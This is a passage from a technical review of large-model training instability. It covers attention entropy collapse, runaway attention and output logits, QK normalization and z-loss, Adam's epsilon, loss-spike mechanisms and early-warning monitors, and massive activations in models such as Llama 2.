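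| Attention | Entropy during training | Learning-rate sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Collapses | 2.30 |
| Softmax within a local window | Collapses | 2.20 |
| σReparam | Collapses | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | Stays high | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel (a smooth, always positive function) | Stays high | 1.95 |
| QK normalization | Stays high | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | Stays high | 1.03 |

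The first and last rows of the table support the softmax explanation, but the middle rows do not. The sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels kept entropy high but were still almost as sensitive to the learning rate as softmax. QK normalization, which keeps the softmax and controls its inputs, did far better than either. Wortsman and colleagues also found instability in small models whose attention had no softmax. Attention can therefore become unstable without entropy collapse, although collapse may still contribute in models that use softmax.

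σReparam's failure here comes with a caveat. The model had no normalization layers, and Hong and Lee applied the method only to the query, key and value matrices, not to every linear layer as Zhai and colleagues usually did. The learned γ can also grow. Hong and Lee saw a similar problem with QK normalization, where unrestricted gains grew rapidly in some layers and entropy fell.

Their link from low entropy to exploding gradients is also incomplete. It relies on an upper bound on a layer's derivative that includes the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is 1 when attention is uniform and √N when each of the N tokens attends to only one token, including the benign case where each attends only to itself. The spectral norm, by contrast, is 1 in that benign case and √N when all tokens attend to the same one.

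### A bad starting point

Entropy can also be low from the first step. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) treats a row of attention weights over T tokens at initialization like a physical system with T possible states of random energy. If the logits' standard deviation is β√(log T), the theory predicts an abrupt change at β = √2 for unrelated tokens and very long sequences. As β rises past this value, attention goes from being spread over many tokens to falling mostly on a few, which the random starting weights determine.

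Attention entropy can be too high as well as too low. Attention that is spread too evenly makes all tokens alike, a failure called rank collapse. Strong residual connections can prevent rank collapse but don't help with entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend combining them with small starting weights. In their tests on simple children's stories, one-layer models with large starting weights quickly reached near-zero entropy and learned poorly. A 60-layer model also failed to train from starting points that were bad according to the theory.

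This is good evidence that oversized starting weights can ruin a run, but it explains little about later failures. For 1,024 tokens, the critical standard deviation of the logits is about 3.7, while common initialization schemes give about 1. In the failing 8-billion-parameter vision model, the logits became extreme only during training. The failures also differ. Giorlandino and Goldt describe a model stuck on arbitrary attention patterns, whereas Zhai and colleagues associate entropy collapse with large gradients and a loss that oscillates or diverges.

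### Separating cause from symptom

Growth of the query and key weights looks like the best candidate for a common cause of falling entropy and instability. It can raise sharpness, spread out the logits and lower entropy, which would explain why these changes so often occur together. Entropy collapse may then make training less stable, especially when many tokens attend to the same few. Low entropy alone is a poor warning sign, since benign collapse would also produce it in a healthy model.

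A decisive experiment would change entropy and logit size separately, starting from a checkpoint saved shortly before a known failure. One branch would let the logits grow but replace each attention weight A with 0.9A + 0.1/T, where T is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, this keeps entropy above about 1 nat however large the logits get. If that branch still diverged, entropy collapse would not be necessary for the failure. A second branch would hold the logits at healthy sizes and lower entropy with a penalty in the loss. If that branch became unstable, low entropy would be harmful by itself. Measuring sharpness and the rank of the attention matrix in both branches would also test the other explanations.

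Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Zhai and colleagues forced entropy down, but the same intervention enlarged the logits. Hong and Lee kept entropy up by replacing the softmax with a kernel, which also changed the whole attention function and its gradients.

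## Can small models reproduce and predict the failures of large ones?

Experiments that separate causes from symptoms are practical mainly in small models, so Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether small models could stand in for large ones. If the highest safe learning rate falls as models grow, a small model trained at a very high learning rate might fail in the same way as a large one trained at an ordinary rate. They called a small model used this way a small-scale proxy.

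### Measuring sensitivity to the learning rate

The team trained GPT-2-style language models on C4, a public collection of web text, for 100,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens each. The models ranged from a few million parameters to 4.8 billion. All used AdamW, with 5,000 steps of warm-up followed by a gradual decay of the learning rate. For each model, the team compared peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and summarized the results in one number:

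LR sensitivity = average over learning rates η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the best of these losses, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. Taking the minimum stops a single exploded run from dominating the average.

With a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, ℓ₀ is about 10.4. Suppose a model ends with losses of 3.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 at five learning rates and diverges at two higher ones. Its sensitivity is (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 7.4 + 7.4) / 7, or about 2.2. If a fix brings the last two losses down to 3.6 and 4.0, sensitivity falls to 0.33, while the best loss stays at 3.0.

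Learning rate sensitivity can mislead on its own. A model that learns nothing at any learning rate gets a perfect score of zero. Some changes also alter what the learning rate means, for example by multiplying each step by the size of the weights, so scores with and without the change can't be meaningfully compared. Wortsman and colleagues recommend always reading the score alongside the full curve of loss against learning rate.

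### Attention logits in small models

Without QK normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. This failure occurred in two models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand, and in both the largest attention logit grew as it had in the large vision model. With QK normalization, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest rate tested.

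The loss curves with and without normalization were indistinguishable up to the learning rate where the unnormalized models broke. This is evidence against the idea that normalization helps mainly by acting like a lower learning rate, since that would have shifted the whole curve. Even with normalization, sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, and it rose faster with added depth than with added width. Longer warm-up reduced this sensitivity, especially in the larger models.

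The logits grew mainly because queries and keys became longer, with little contribution from the angles between them. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that the growth appears in attention first because the logits grow with the square of the weights, while the other activations grow in proportion to them.

To test whether softmax caused the logits to grow, the team replaced it with a pointwise function that sets negative logits to zero, squares the rest and scales them by sequence length. The logits still grew, but the two versions may fail differently. With the pointwise function, doubling both the query and key matrices multiplies a positive logit by 4 and its attention weight by 16, so the block's output can explode. Softmax prevents this because its weights add up to one.

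The team also tried muP, which adjusts learning rates, and in its full form initial weights too, as a model gets wider. It is meant to keep the best learning rate the same at every width, so that engineers can tune a small model and reuse the setting on a larger one. muP did this, but it didn't make models less sensitive to the learning rate, and they still needed QK normalization at high learning rates.

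### Output logits and z-loss

Google's engineers had met another instability while training PaLM, a large language model from 2022, and Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it too. It concerns the output logits y, which the softmax turns into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The loss for one token is log Z − y_target. Adding the same constant to every output logit changes both terms equally, so the loss doesn't hold the logits at any particular level. They can drift far below zero while the predictions remain reasonable.

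The remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the training loss. For output logits of 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. Subtracting 100 from each logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves log Z to −97.6 and raises the penalty to 0.95. Training then pushes the logits back towards the level where Z is 1 and each logit equals the logarithm of its probability.

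In a model of 2.4 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and the loss diverged towards the end of training. Failures from attention logits came early instead. Without weight decay, models of every size had the output-logit instability, and z-loss fixed it. Weight decay alone also prevented it in the larger models.

Wortsman and colleagues don't explain why the drift ends in divergence. Rounding is one possible reason, because they trained their models in BF16, where neighbouring numbers around −1,000 are 4 apart. That spacing is too coarse to represent a gap of 1 between two logits, which is enough to split the probability between them 0.73 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues observed that a 32-bit run stayed stable while its output logits grew, which would fit this explanation.

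### Forecasting a failure at 4.8 billion parameters

Reproducing a known failure is easier than predicting one. The prediction used the largest attention logit in the first block, where logits were usually highest, at step 2,000 of each run without QK normalization. Earlier values were uninformative, and much later, the unstable runs had already diverged.

Every run whose logit exceeded 10,000 at that point diverged. At each learning rate, the team fitted a quadratic curve to the logits of the models they had already trained and extended it to larger sizes. For a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the value the curve predicted.

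This is a real forecast, but it is a single case. The team chose the threshold after seeing which runs had failed. They also already knew that the highest safe learning rate fell with size, so they might have made the same guess from the loss curves alone. The logit's advantage is that it is available after 2% of the run.

A further experiment tested whether large attention logits do harm without a high learning rate or a large model. In a network of 10 million parameters, the team rescaled all queries and keys so that the largest logit was roughly a chosen value κ. The loss began to worsen at a κ of about 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than the loss of the same network with every attention and feed-forward layer removed, which can only predict the next token from the current one.

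That suggests that logits near the threshold are harmful in themselves. But the experiment imposed the scale throughout training, and the model learned badly instead of learning and then diverging. It is also weak evidence about a network with only a few extreme heads, such as the attention-sink heads that Das and colleagues found in the healthy Qwen2.5.

### Gradients as small as Adam's epsilon

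The team then looked for poorly documented problems by tracking other internal diagnostics as models grew. The root mean square of the gradient entries fell as model size and learning rate increased. At the largest size and highest rate, it approached Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸.

Adam's ε term halves the step when √v equals ε and cuts it to a tenth when √v is ε/9. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a layer could collapse if its updates are too small to offset the decay. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and mitigated a collapse in gradient size, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. A larger ε can only shorten Adam's steps for a given gradient, so updates that are too small can apparently destabilize training as well as slow it.

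The instability from attention logits and the one from ε may both come from growing weights, which enlarge the logits and the residual stream. The larger residual stream shrinks the gradients.

Several of the same researchers later tested ε more widely in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They trained models with eight blocks and hidden states of 128 to 16,384 numbers, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They compared several parameterizations, which are rules for how starting weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates should change with width. In theory, gradients in the hidden layers of a standard network shrink with the square root of the width, or by a factor of 11 over this range. In the mean-field parameterization they shrink with the width to the power 1.5, or by a factor of about 1,450.

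The team tried a constant ε of 10⁻¹⁵, an ε scaled separately for each layer, and Adam-atan2, a version of Adam that replaces the division with an arctangent and needs no ε. All three substantially improved mean-field models, but standard and muP models did not improve at these sizes.

This weakens the case for treating ε as an urgent problem in ordinary models, though unlike the original, this comparison already had a baseline ε of 10⁻⁹ and kept the models at the same depth. Everett and colleagues also found that too small an ε can cause instability, presumably the numerical problem that ε is meant to prevent. They consider 10⁻⁸ probably acceptable for standard models of up to a billion parameters and recommend smaller or layer-specific values for larger ones.

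Later experiments also found that a large ε does more harm at greater widths. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers small models that combine attention with state-space layers, which also carry information along a sequence. At the best learning rate, any ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ gave nearly the same loss. An ε of 10⁻⁴ raised the loss by 0.10 nats at a width of 256 and by 0.30 nats at a width of 1,024.

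*How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses this effect to build a new kind of small-scale proxy. Larger models were too expensive to train, so the paper raises ε in small ones to mimic the shrinking gradients. Updates began to vanish, and the router, which decides which feed-forward networks process a token, learned less. Setting ε separately for each layer worked better.

Two papers on transferring settings from small models to large ones scale Adam's ε with the gradients. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), lowering ε as networks get deeper widened the range of starting values that gave a competitive loss. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) corrects that paper's rule for the final matrix. Interpretability tools have needed a similar adjustment. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), averaging gradients over a batch made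 them so small that Adam needed an ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and less for some of the largest autoencoders.

### Other architectures and noisy data

Wortsman and colleagues studied only slow divergence, in one family of models with one main optimizer. The attention-logit result has since held up in other models. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models in the style of Llama 3, including mixture-of-experts versions, with 20 random seeds per setting. At high learning rates, all the runs that diverged had a largest logit above about 4,000 at step 1,000. The threshold was the same for dense models of 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier threshold of 10,000 to measuring earlier in a shorter schedule.

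Running 20 seeds also showed that some runs above the threshold finished normally. Crossing it therefore indicates that a configuration is risky, but doesn't determine whether a particular run will fail.

Noisy data caused failures that this threshold would miss. Zhang and colleagues inserted random tokens, drawn from a set of five, into clean text and used a learning rate at which none of the 20 clean runs diverged. Noisy runs began to diverge once their largest logits passed about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000, even when every run failed. Adding layers made divergence much more common, while widening the network had little effect. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise.

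Zhang and colleagues propose the two thresholds to tell the causes of divergence apart, since a diverging run with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000 probably has bad data. They call the failures mechanistically distinct, and the weights support this, since they grew with the learning rate but not with the amount of noise. But QK normalization prevented every noise-induced divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, including at 70% noise, where all 20 unnormalized runs had failed. Attention logits therefore seem to matter in both cases. The thresholds also depend on the warm-up and the step at which the logits are measured, so an engineer would have to recalibrate them for a new recipe.

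Large batches can lead to the same failure. In *MERIT* (2025), the largest logit of the first attention layer rose sharply when GPT models were trained with AdamW on large batches. The cause is more likely the higher learning rate that large batches usually need than the batch size itself, because Wortsman and colleagues found that batch size made little difference to sensitivity, at least up to four times their default.

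### Muon and normalized transformers

The same kind of test exposes failures with Muon. *MUSEC* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) trained models of 491 million, 613 million and 1.63 billion parameters at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8. At the highest rate, Muon failed at all three sizes, while Muon with QK-Clip failed at two and ended with a much worse loss at the third.

Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that attention logits are too narrow a diagnostic for Muon. In the 613-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.2, the spectral norms of the query, key, value, output and feed-forward matrices rose to between 300 and 400. QK-Clip reduced the growth of the query and key norms but left the others high. Liu and colleagues propose an optimizer that caps large singular values in each update and leaves small ones alone, whereas Muon makes them all about equal. With their optimizer, the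 norms stayed below 10 and training remained stable.

Other small-scale results point the same way:

- In *Muown* (2026), Muon diverged in a 124-million-parameter model at learning rates where a variant that controls the length of each weight row was still close to its best. Muon's best rate also fell as models got wider.
- In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), QK-Clip was unstable at high learning rates, while either QK normalization or a controlled learning rate for queries and keys kept the largest logits in check.
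- *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) includes tests in which the best learning rate for a narrow Muon model was not quite the best for a wide one.

Small models can also hide a problem if their design already contains the fix. Wang and colleagues saw stable logits in a model trained with Muon, but that model normalized its queries and keys, so it can't show that an unnormalized one would be safe. *Motif 3* (2026) trained a large model with Muon and, instead of relying on a forecast, measured the largest logit of every head every ten steps. It applied QK-Clip when that logit exceeded 100, or 200 in a later stage with long texts.

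The normalized transformer, nGPT, is a different test because it removes much of the growth that Wortsman and colleagues blamed for instability. It rescales hidden states, queries, keys and the columns or rows of weight matrices to length 1, and it trains without warm-up or weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) found that nGPT's best learning rate still changed with width and with the length of training, so the best rate for a small nGPT may not suit a large one.

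New scaling rules, derived partly from measurements of how weights and activations line up, restored the transfer of the best learning rate across width, depth and training length. For the matrices inside the blocks, the learning rate scales with width to the power −3/4 and with the number of training tokens to the power −1/3. A model four times as wide that trains on eight times as many tokens should therefore use about 18% of the small model's rate for these matrices. Models trained with these rules performed at least as well as the original nGPT.

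## What comes before a sudden loss spike?

When training diverges slowly, engineers have thousands of steps to read their diagnostics, but a spike can drive the loss up sharply within two or three steps. Researchers have looked for earlier signs in the curvature of the loss surface, Adam's running averages and the size of the weights. Each sign corresponds to a different explanation of why spikes happen.

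### Steps that overshoot

Steps overshoot once the learning rate η times the steepness exceeds 2, so stable training seems to require that sharpness, the steepness in the worst direction, stay below 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with plain gradient descent on the full dataset and saw sharpness settle close to 2/η. Researchers call this behavior the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues describe it as in tension with the classical stability conditions.

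Training can continue where the loss is too steep for the learning rate because overshooting sometimes corrects itself. For example, with the two-parameter loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.95, the valley floor is stable only where its steepness, w₁² + w₂², is below 2.11. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* includes a run that starts on a steeper part. The parameters bounce between the valley walls, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The bouncing moves the parameters to a flatter part of the floor, where they settle at a steepness of 2.01. The loss therefore spikes and recovers without any bad data. The flattest points of the floor have steepness 2, so no point on it is stable at a learning rate above 1.

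Whether one step raises the loss depends on the direction of that step. For a gradient g and a small enough step,

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² (1 − ηk/2)

where θ stands for the parameters and k is the steepness along the gradient. The loss rises when ηk exceeds 2. Since k is usually smaller than the sharpness, sharpness can pass 2/η while the loss keeps falling. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, point to earlier experiments in which brief crossings caused no pronounced spike. High sharpness therefore indicates risk but says little about timing.

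It is also unclear how well this account applies to large language models, which train with Adam on small random batches. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether these models' loss spikes are self-correcting overshoots, crossings of the stability boundary, or escapes from one basin of the loss surface into another.

### Adam's outdated average

Adam takes steps that are too large when v, its running average of the squared gradient, lags behind a jump in the gradient. With common settings, v covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, while m, the running average of the gradient itself, covers only the last 10.

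Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so each step is one learning rate long, and then jumps to 10 and stays there. The next step is 1.8 learning rates long, the eighth is 4.6, and the length peaks at about 5.2 on the 17th. If v, the running average of squared gradients, had the same short memory as m, the running average of gradients, no step would exceed one learning rate, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

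In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found this lag before loss spikes in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Spikes consistently came one to eight steps after v began to underestimate the squared gradients in the patch embedding, the layer that turns image patches into vectors. In runs without stability measures, the ratio of the squared gradient to v predicted the spikes. Spikes became more common as the models grew and less common when v gave more weight to recent gradients.

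Their remedy, StableAdamW, uses update clipping, a technique from the earlier optimizer AdaFactor. It averages the ratio of the squared gradient to v and lowers the learning rate when that average is large. In the example above, the ratio is 1 before the jump and about 91 just after it.

Ordinary gradient clipping shortens the gradient only when its total length exceeds a fixed limit, so it can miss a jump in one layer's gradient. If the gradient for the rest of the network has length 0.9 and the patch embedding's grows from 0.01 to 0.1, the total length rises only from 0.900 to 0.906. Clipping at 1 would leave the gradient unchanged, although that layer's steps would soon be several times too long. In tests on a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, StableAdamW avoided loss spikes and did better than gradient clipping.

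This is strong evidence that oversized updates help cause spikes in these models, because StableAdamW changes only the size of the update. The result doesn't explain why the gradients jumped. With the usual settings, Adam can't move a parameter by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step, so the damage probably comes from a whole layer moving in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues cite a related account by Molybog and others, in which gradients and v both decay towards zero in the early layers until a large gradient occurs.

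The warning is about as short as the one from the gradient norm on the *K2-Horizon* flagship. A person can't react in time, but an optimizer can apply a rule like update clipping at every step.

### Weights that shrink to a critical size

Li and colleagues describe a slower build-up, which starts with weights whose size doesn't affect the model's output. If a layer's output goes straight into a normalization step, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change the model's output, because the normalization removes the factor of two. Scaling the weights u to αu leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the gradient by 1/α and the curvature by 1/α². Halving the weights quadruples the curvature because a step of the same length turns the shorter weight vector through a larger angle.

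Combining this with the condition that η times the curvature must not exceed 2 gives a smallest safe size for the weights:

critical norm = √(ηρ/2), with ρ = ‖u‖² × (sharpness in the directions of u)

Rescaling the weights leaves ρ unchanged. For example, weights with a norm of 10 and a sharpness of 50 have a ρ of 5,000. At a learning rate of 0.003, the critical norm is 2.7, so these weights could shrink by almost three quarters before training became unstable. Li and colleagues also derive a second limit from the steepness along the gradient, which marks where a single step should raise the loss.

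Weight decay can push the weights towards this limit. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) gives the standard rule:

new weights = (1 − η × decay) × weights − η × update

The update usually increases the norm of the weights, and the decay term reduces it. If the decay is strong enough, the weights keep shrinking while the model's predictions barely change, so the spike can't be predicted from the loss.

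Li and colleagues trained small image classifiers with and without normalization. Stronger weight decay caused loss spikes only in the networks with normalization. In simple networks, spikes lined up with periods when a layer's norm stayed below the predicted limit. The researchers filtered out brief crossings of that limit, so the match looks cleaner than it would in live monitoring.

They also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens with weight decay coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 1. Spikes were more frequent at higher coefficients. In a smaller transformer, the direction of greatest curvature lay mostly in the feed-forward weights, and removing weight decay from those weights greatly reduced the number of spikes. The same change in the 187-million-parameter model made spikes rarer and lowered the loss throughout training.

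The evidence for language models is weaker than for the small networks. Transformers are not completely insensitive to the size of their weights, and the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while the language model used AdamW. The weight decay was also strong. For comparison, Wortsman, Dettmers and their co-authors used 0.2 in their CLIP experiments. The results make shrinking weights a plausible cause of spikes under strong decay, but they don't show that shrinking weights cause the spikes in most large runs.

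This account complicates the case for QK normalization. Normalization makes the output independent of the size of the query and key matrices, so too much weight decay could in principle shrink them to their critical size.

Shrinking weights can also make a gradient-norm monitor misleading. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) traced a late rise in gradient norm to an interaction between weight decay, normalization and the learning-rate schedule. The rule above suggests how this can happen. If updates have a steady length and are at right angles to the weights, the growth they cause balances the shrinkage from weight decay when the weights' length is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would eventually halve the weights and so double the gradients, without changing what the model computes. Defazio's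 correction removed the rise and lowered the loss throughout training. A decaying learning rate can't explain all late instability, though, because spikes also persisted late in the *K2-Horizon* runs, and the flagship's learning rate did not decay.

### Gradients that grow on the way back

In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) assumed that sudden growth in the gradient norm causes the loss spike, and studied how to keep that norm small. The gradient passes backwards through every block, and each block can increase its norm. They bounded this increase using the spectral norm of each block's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input.

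If every block could stretch the gradient by 5%, 64 blocks could multiply it by about 23, compared with only 1.9 at 1% per block. Takase and colleagues derived two conditions for keeping the stretch small. First, the blocks' contributions should be small, which small initial weights achieve. Second, the shortcut, the part of the hidden state that bypasses the blocks, should be large. A large shortcut helps in a pre-norm network because normalization divides by the size of the hidden state, so the same change has less effect when the hidden state is larger.

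In their experiments, methods that met both conditions prevented spikes. This supports the design rule more than the assumption behind it, because the gradient's growth may already be part of the spike. The shortcut also can't be made arbitrarily large, because gradients in large models can become so small that Adam's ε slows learning.

### Monitors that warn thousands of steps ahead

In *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of instability that appear long before the gradient jumps. They judged curvature too compute-intensive to measure routinely in the largest runs. The largest attention logit is also hard to measure, because FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, never stores the full matrix of logits.

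The first monitor targets rounding errors in FlashAttention's gradient computation. At low precision these errors lean the same way, so they add up along a few directions of the weights, while random errors partly cancel. After 10,000 equal contributions, the biased part has grown 10,000-fold and the random part only about 100-fold. The monitor works as follows:

1. Subtract a copy of the weights saved some steps earlier, 500 in the revised version of the paper.
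2. Compute the singular values σᵢ of the difference and set pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ².
3. Compute exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), the effective number of directions in which the weights have moved.

Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10. If one direction holds 91% of the total and nine others hold 1% each, the value is 1.6. The most sensitive variant measures the change in the product of the query and key matrices, because attention depends on these matrices only through their product.

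In the original version, the loss diverged near step 22,000. The query–key measure had collapsed about 17,000 steps earlier, by step 5,000, and the measure on the weights about 9,000 steps earlier, by step 13,000. The revision, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a shorter lead. It tested a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which each token used about 1 billion. Huang and colleagues injected faults by deleting fraction bits from numbers in the gradient computation. The most severe fault left every affected number as a power of two.

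With that fault, the loss began rising near step 19,000. At step 15,000, the weight updates already had 13% fewer effective directions than in a healthy run, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling and benchmark accuracy was still improving. With a milder fault, the loss began rising near step 36,000, and the query–key measure was 26% below the healthy run's at step 35,000. The revision does not keep the original's 17,000-step lead, so 4,000 steps is the safer estimate of the warning time.

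The second monitor covers the router in a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the router gives a probability to every feed-forward network, or expert. Huang and colleagues track the entropy of these probabilities, which approaches zero when one expert dominates. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lowered it. The two monitors also helped locate faults. At step 15,000 with the severe attention fault, router entropy was within 0.6% of its value in the healthy run, while the query–key measure was about 13% below its healthy value.

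Neither version gives a false-alarm rate, and several results suggest that false alarms could be common:

- The mildest attention fault lowered the query–key measure by 10% at step 35,000, but the revision marks no rise in loss for that run.
- Router entropy dipped and then recovered in several runs that used a balancing loss to spread tokens across experts.
- Finished models vary widely. Router entropy averaged 94% of its maximum in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and about 49% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

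A fixed threshold would therefore be hard to set, and healthy updates can also occupy few directions. Huang and colleagues compared each faulty run with a healthy run of the same model. A team training its largest model normally has no healthy run to compare against, so it would need to take its baseline from a smaller run or an earlier phase. The computation is fast. For a matrix of size 4,000, a shortcut that computes on a much smaller matrix instead cut the time on one Huawei processor from 3.6 seconds to 0.12.

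The faults were also injected, and the original version tested only one kind per monitor. In the revised attention runs, the loss started rising thousands of steps after the damage began, which resembles slow divergence more than the abrupt jumps in K2-Horizon. The monitors may give no warning of a spike that starts with a jump in the gradient.

Other early-warning tools also need a healthy reference. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) presents a small recurrent model that learns from the logged gradients, losses and optimizer statistics of healthy runs and flags departures from them. *Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* repeatedly runs a statistical test of whether a spike will occur within a set number of steps, given the measurements so far, so that misses and false alarms can be counted.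 Its measurement simulates updates from a frozen copy of the optimizer's state to see how far they would move the model's internal representations. Gradient and update norms don't capture this movement.

### Treating the symptom or the cause

Teams training early large models mostly dealt with instability after it appeared. When PaLM's training became unstable, Google's engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batch where the trouble appeared. The team behind GLM-130B, another large language model of that period, also reported loss spikes and divergence. Skipping a batch makes sense if its data caused the spike. But if the weights or optimizer state are already bad, the next batch can set off another spike, as Chen and colleagues found in small models.

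| Remedy | What it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The length of the gradient | The 187-million-parameter model of Li and colleagues had spikes despite clipping at 1 |
| Skipping a batch or rolling back | The damage after a spike | Rescued runs at PaLM and K2-Horizon, sometimes after many attempts |
| Update clipping | Steps that are too long because v lags | No spikes in a billion-parameter CLIP model |
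| Shorter memory for v | The lag itself | Fewer spikes in CLIP models |
| No weight decay on feed-forward weights | Shrinking weights | Fewer spikes and lower loss at 187 million parameters |
| Small initial weights, large shortcut | Growth of the gradient across blocks | Prevented spikes in the tests of Takase and colleagues |

The remedies in the lower rows prevent spikes more reliably, but each one depends on the right diagnosis, and teams usually have to choose them before the run starts. Architecture can sometimes change mid-run, as when Marin 32B's developers added QK normalization. Engineers still use rollback because it works for any cause and needs only a saved checkpoint.

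Accounts differ on what is a symptom and what is a cause. Liu and colleagues argue that soft caps on logits, QK normalization and QK-Clip all treat symptoms when the optimizer is Muon. They think the cause is that Muon takes equal steps in weak and strong directions, which makes weights grow throughout the network. They add that QK normalization doesn't fit multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that never computes the full keys during inference. Treating a symptom can still be enough in practice. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with QK-Clip and reported no loss spikes.

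## Where do massive activations come from?

Researchers usually notice loss spikes and runaway attention logits because a training run is failing. Massive activations also occur in models that trained normally and work well, so researchers found them by examining finished models. Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded the hidden states after every layer (an attention block plus the feed-forward block that follows it). They call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden states.

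| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Affected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first period or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short sentence, the hidden states after one layer of Llama 2 7B contain about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. Massive activations appear at the same coordinates for every input. Their values can exceed 15,000 in Llama 2 70B, and in Google's Gemma 3 they exceeded the largest number FP16 can hold, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Vision transformers have them too, at fixed coordinates but on varying image patches.

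### Constants that the model depends on

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the two largest values in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, each with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its average. Mingjie Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual.

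Setting massive activations to zero ruined both models tested. In Llama 2 13B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 5,729. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the 7B model, perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, slightly below the 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect.

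Replacing the massive values with their averages had almost no effect. Perplexity in the 7B model stayed at 5.47, and accuracy went from 68.95% to 68.94%. The model depends on these values, but they don't have to vary with the input. Mingjie Sun's team therefore describes them as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the text.

### One block writes them and another cancels them

Shangwen Sun and colleagues at New York University found that in Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the massive activations to the residual stream. The middle blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less at those coordinates, so the values persist. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the hidden state back to a normal range before the final prediction. The other six models they list follow the same pattern, with one or two early blocks adding the values and one to four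 late blocks cancelling them.

The early block is always a feed-forward block. In these models it computes

output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the normalized hidden state of one token and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

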